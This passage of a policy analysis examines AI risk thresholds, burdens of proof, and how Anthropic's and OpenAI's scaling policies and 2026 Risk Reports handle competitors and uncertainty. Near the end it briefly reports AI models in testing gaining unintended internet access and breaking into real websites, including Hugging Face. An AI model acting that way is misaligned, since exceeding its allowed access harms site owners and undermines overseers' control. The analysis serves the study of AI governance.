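When the range of estimates includes the limit, the regulator needs a rule for deciding whether the model passes. In the familiar-attack example, added risk was between 0.001 and 0.3 points, and the limit was 0.1. If experts treat the baseline as equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the multiplier as equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 4, the median added risk is about 0.02 points. The average is about 0.04 points because a few high values pull it up. The model passes if the regulator uses the median or the average, but fails if it uses the upper bound.

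The average suits a regulator that only wants to limit expected harm, because an uncertain probability of disaster produces the same expected harm as a known probability equal to its average. The middle estimate would understate the expected harm by half in this example. A regulator that uses the upper bound adds a margin of safety but also stops more harmless models.

Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. They note that some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would justify. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and one in a billion a year for one that kills 1,000, which is 10,000 times stricter for 100 times as many deaths.

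The burden of proof can matter as much as the estimate, because the same data can support opposite decisions depending on who bears it. If a regulator has to show that AI helped the novices before it can restrict a model, the trial by Hong and colleagues is not sufficient evidence. If a developer has to show that its models less than double the success rate, the trial is not sufficient either, because the interval reaches 2.62.

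The burden of proof also affects what research developers want to do. A developer that can release a model until someone proves harm has little reason to pay for a large trial, because a small one rarely finds a statistically significant danger. A developer that has to prove safety needs a large trial. If a model had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded without it, the developer would need roughly 600 people in each group for a 90% chance of showing that the ratio was below 2. That is about eight times the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues, and laboratory trials are slow and expensive.

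For the new hazard, no trial would be large enough to show that a ratio limit was met, but a developer could still show that the added risk was small. Requiring proof of safety is therefore much more reasonable under a limit on added risk than under a ratio limit, at least for hazards of this kind.

### Two precautionary decisions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3. The uplift trial had not settled whether the model required those safeguards, and Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic was still working out whether it had definitely crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that evaluating capabilities is "inherently challenging" and takes longer as models approach a threshold.

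OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had reached the threshold until the start of September. If it had waited for proof before pausing, work on a Critical model would have continued under weaker controls for about three and a half weeks.

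The case for the rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so one suspicion that proved correct does not show that the rule is good in general. Suppose safeguards impose a burden equivalent to 1 unit of harm, whether or not the model needs them, and would prevent 20 units of harm if the model is over the threshold. They are then worth having whenever the chance that it is over exceeds 5%. A ban that prevented the same harm but imposed a burden of 10 units would be worth having only if that chance exceeded 50%.

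Treating doubtful cases as dangerous therefore makes most sense when the response imposes little burden and is easy to undo. Both companies could relax their safeguards if later tests were reassuring. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it should require much stronger evidence of safety.

"Cannot rule out" is also vague without a level of confidence. One company might use the phrase when it thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is over a threshold, and another only at 30%. A company should set this level, like its baseline, before it sees its results.

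Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the final number. They also suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could trigger further in-depth tests, perhaps by outsiders. For the familiar attack, the most useful follow-up would be better evidence about the baseline. If the experts could show that the baseline was below 0.03%, the added risk would be below 0.09 percentage points even if the model quadrupled the baseline, and the model would pass without new tests of its capabilities.

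## Whether one developer can keep an absolute limit alone

In this section, an "absolute" limit caps the risk from one developer's own models, whatever other developers do. Even if a company treats every doubtful case as dangerous, a rival can release a more dangerous model with no safeguards. Anthropic has had a written position on this since 2023, and over time it has made its own limits depend more on what other companies do.

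### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions, 2023 to 2025

Under its first policy, Anthropic would not loosen its restrictions just because a rival was reckless, for example by using weak filters. But it could imagine loosening them, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic said it would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If there were none, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the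 one it could not yet secure. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to take these stricter steps.

A footnote in the same version contained a much wider exception than the 2023 one. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic listed no change to this clause in its notes on the two 2025 revisions, so the clause probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite.

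The footnote required only a sufficiently dangerous competitor, instead of the global emergency or government advice Anthropic had needed before. Its reasoning is the same as in OpenAI's clause on rivals, because it compares Anthropic's model with a world that already contains the competitor's. But Anthropic measured help with weapons against the online resources of 2023. It therefore used a fixed baseline to judge whether its model was dangerous, but could use a moving one to decide how to respond.

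### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced this arrangement in version 3.0 of the policy, explaining the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It argued that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, and that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe by letting the least careful developers take the lead.

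Anthropic used concern for total risk as a reason to give up an absolute limit on its own risk. Keeping such a limit can increase total risk if it requires a company to pause and the pause increases the danger from others by more than it reduces the danger from that company. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic's own plan is fairly firm. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, although it cannot guarantee that they will always stop attackers who adapt.

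The change matters more for automated AI research. The 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights of a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In 2026, security of about that strength became a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic's own plan does not commit the company to any particular level of protection against states.

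When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, it therefore did not have to reach that level of security first. The old threshold was slightly different. It required the effective training compute of the world's best model to grow roughly a thousandfold in a year, compared with 35-fold in a normal year, so meeting the 2026 threshold does not prove that Anthropic would have met the old one.

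The timing of the rewrite suggests that uncertainty about model capabilities, as well as competition, put pressure on the old commitments. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not show otherwise, so growing uncertainty would have made its commitments more demanding. The timing does not establish a motive, and crossing that threshold would not by itself have required a pause.

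A company can reasonably defend withdrawing a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Leaving in place a promise it expects to break would mislead everyone who relies on it, and announcing the change early at least gives governments time to respond. But outsiders gain little from a limit that the company withdraws whenever it is about to matter.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of AI companies in general in his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He predicts that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to keep their commitments even when doing so does them some real harm, and to require much better reasons before relaxing a rule because of a pending release. He would still allow rules to be relaxed, because otherwise companies would never adopt strict ones. He also expects companies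 to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, loosening it in some ways and tightening it in others. In May, for instance, it narrowed the threshold for novel weapons to models that could replace scarce experts, but lowered the required damage from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. In April it gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy.

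### When stopping alone reduces the risk

Whether a careful developer should stop depends on how stopping would affect the risk from everyone else. In the earlier example, three developers each had an 80% chance of building a superintelligence and a 10% chance of making it safe. Suppose one of them is more careful, with a 50% chance of making its system safe. It could continue at full speed, quit, or pause for safety work and then resume. Suppose pausing would raise its chance of making the system safe to 80% but reduce its chance of building the first superintelligence, if anyone builds one, from a third to a fifth.

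| Careful developer's choice | Risk if the first system decides the outcome | Risk if any unsafe system is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 76.1% | 95.3% |
| Pause, then resume | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| Quit | 86.4% | 92.2% |

If the first system decides the outcome, quitting is by far the worst choice because it leaves the race to developers with only a 10% chance of success. This supports Anthropic's argument. But if any unsafe system is fatal, quitting is the best of the three choices, because one more developer can only increase the danger.

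Pausing is better than continuing under both assumptions, though this depends on how far the developer falls behind. If the first system decides the outcome, the total risk is 0.992 × (0.9 − *f*(*s* − 0.1)), where *f* is the developer's chance of being first and *s* is its chance of making its system safe. A pause lowers the risk if it increases *f*(*s* − 0.1), the chance of being first multiplied by the developer's safety advantage over its rivals. If the pause cut the chance of being first to a tenth, the risk would rise to 82.3%, and continuing would be better.

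Anthropic's warning is therefore much more convincing for a long halt than for a short delay. A company that stops for years may lose the staff, money and models it needs for safety research, but one that delays training by six weeks, as Anthropic did in 2026, probably loses little. The argument also depends on rivals carrying on as before. If a pause led even one of them to take more care, it would be worth more than the table indicates.

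A more awkward assumption is that the developer is safer than its rivals. If all three developers believe this of themselves, all three have a reason to continue. But if each has only a 10% chance of making its system safe, the risk is 89.3%, the same as if none had worried about safety. Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its competitors is weak evidence that it is, though it may well be right.

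The argument also applies much better to stopping AI development than to keeping ordinary safeguards. A developer can block questions about biological weapons and continue its research, though it loses some customers. Anthropic's decision to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do suggests that it considers this loss acceptable. One company can probably keep an absolute limit on its own misuse risk for as long as filters and monitoring are enough to meet it. Keeping the limit becomes much harder once the only way to meet it is not to build or release the model.

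### What Anthropic must report

Anthropic has partly replaced its old limit with a duty to disclose. Under version 3.4, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, it must assess the "remaining absolute risk", meaning the risk left after its safeguards. It must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, it must say so, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

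Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes full candour about the overall risk as the reports' main aim. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a way for the company to signal when it considers the industry's risk unacceptable. Such a warning could carry unusual weight because Anthropic would be admitting that its own business was part of the problem, but it would reduce the risk only if somebody acted on it.

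If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but decides to continue, partly because its own contribution is small, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also say what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

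Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This requirement is stronger in one respect than the 2025 arrangement, under which the company could lower the required safeguards by changing the policy, after consulting the Trust but without needing its consent.

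The new rule's strength depends on what counts as a major role, which Anthropic does not define. The company could also argue that its work at the frontier benefits the world through its safety research and influence on policy. That is formally an argument about benefits, but it relies partly on rivals being less careful, because the world would gain less from Anthropic's presence if every developer were equally careful. A comparison with rivals could therefore influence the decision without anyone calling it marginal risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve the report by themselves.

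### The Risk Reports of 2026

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gave "absolute" yet another meaning. There, absolute risk is the risk across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems.

This hypothetical absolute risk is useful because a developer can estimate it without knowing its rivals' safeguards. It also prevents a company from looking safe just because it is one of many. In the earlier budget for biological risk, a developer that contributed 8 in 100,000 a year would report 40, the total if all five developers were like it. But it would still report 40 if the other four contributed 24 each and the true total was 104. The measure shows whether a company's practices would be acceptable if everyone adopted them, but not the actual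 total risk.

Anthropic rated four dangers in February:

| Danger | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Existing types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic had described its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but these ratings are words without probabilities. Two readers could agree that a risk is "very low" while one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in a million. Anthropic came closest to giving a number for sabotage, where it was mainly concerned with anything that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50%. That is a relative increase, and the summary doesn't give the baseline it applies to.

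In the February summary, Anthropic justified its decision to continue by saying that the risks were low and that continued development passed a societal cost-benefit test because it kept the company in a position to do useful things. For instance, Anthropic expected to make safer practices practical and to inform the world about AI. Such benefits depend partly on what rivals do, but Anthropic did not point to worse models elsewhere or rely on marginal risk as its policy defines the term.

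The second report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI, the danger it had previously called sabotage, from very low to low. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz writes that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but finds several of the arguments for it unconvincing.

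The August report also showed that the earlier account of biological risk was mistaken. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with such weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic then retroactively changed its rating for existing types of weapons. For most of that period, Anthropic was operating under its old absolute commitment, and no competitor had forced it to leave the filters off. A developer that wants to keep an absolute limit on its own therefore also has to know whether its safeguards are working.

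The rating for automated research was low in August. The blog describes this as unchanged, although the rating in Anthropic's original February table was very low. Anthropic may have revised the rating between February and August, since METR (2026) reviewed this part of the February report and expected the company to update the public version.

None of the August ratings appears to have been higher than low. Mowshowitz notes that the report covers both absolute and marginal risk, but the special rules on marginal risk apply only when industry-wide risk is high. So there is no sign that either report's decision to continue rested mainly on rivals' models, and Anthropic has yet to show how it would apply those rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

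### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, which it lists in Appendix A of version 3.4. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The last row of this table is an inference from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
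| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
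| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and may be unsafe | No specific commitment to delay |

In the first situation, the length of the delay depends on the size of the lead. Anthropic does not specify how long a lead must be to count as significant, but suppose the threshold is three months and Anthropic is eight months ahead. It could have to delay for up to five months, after which its lead would no longer be significant. If making the model safe took a year, the commitment to delay would expire long before the work was finished.

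The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to prevent the commitment from applying. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was dangerous, so it stayed bound even if it knew nothing about its rivals. The new commitment for the second situation would not apply in that case, because Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are safe.

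The November determination may have made these commitments relevant for the first time, but it rested partly on expected future models, while the appendix refers to a model that crosses the threshold. If such a model exists or is imminent, Anthropic would have trouble showing that no competitor was close, since OpenAI had released Astra two months earlier. It would also have trouble showing that all its competitors were safe, because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. On the public evidence, Anthropic seems most likely to be in the situation with no specific commitment.

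Anthropic can still do more than the appendix requires. It clarified in April 2026 that it could pause in any circumstances, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. These statements make a voluntary pause easier to defend inside the company, but outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to pausing.

### Slowing down together

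In the autumn of 2026, calls for a coordinated slowdown addressed the weakness in all these arrangements. If several companies slow down at once, each loses less ground than it would by stopping alone. In the example of three developers where the first system decides the outcome, the total risk is 76.1% if one developer has a 50% chance of making its system safe, and 49.6% if all three do. No developer could achieve this reduction alone, and each might refuse to try without assurance that the others would too.

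The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company could still hold back unilaterally despite competition. But both were temporary, and neither shows that a company could do so for years while others caught up.

OpenAI's call in November for shared safety standards could help with the second situation in Appendix A. If companies published comparable evidence about their safeguards, Anthropic could establish that its competitors were safe, and would then have to match them. Promises to slow down would not be enough, because the commitment depends on evidence of safety.

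Anthropic recommends going further than voluntary coordination. It wants countries to harmonise their rules, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether their arguments are good enough. Until then, independent auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work by agreement with the companies.

Such a system could also make strict limits easier to meet. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats, because a stolen model would still be subject to the same rules. As more countries and companies join, each developer has fewer attackers to defend against, whereas a developer acting alone has to prepare for all of them.
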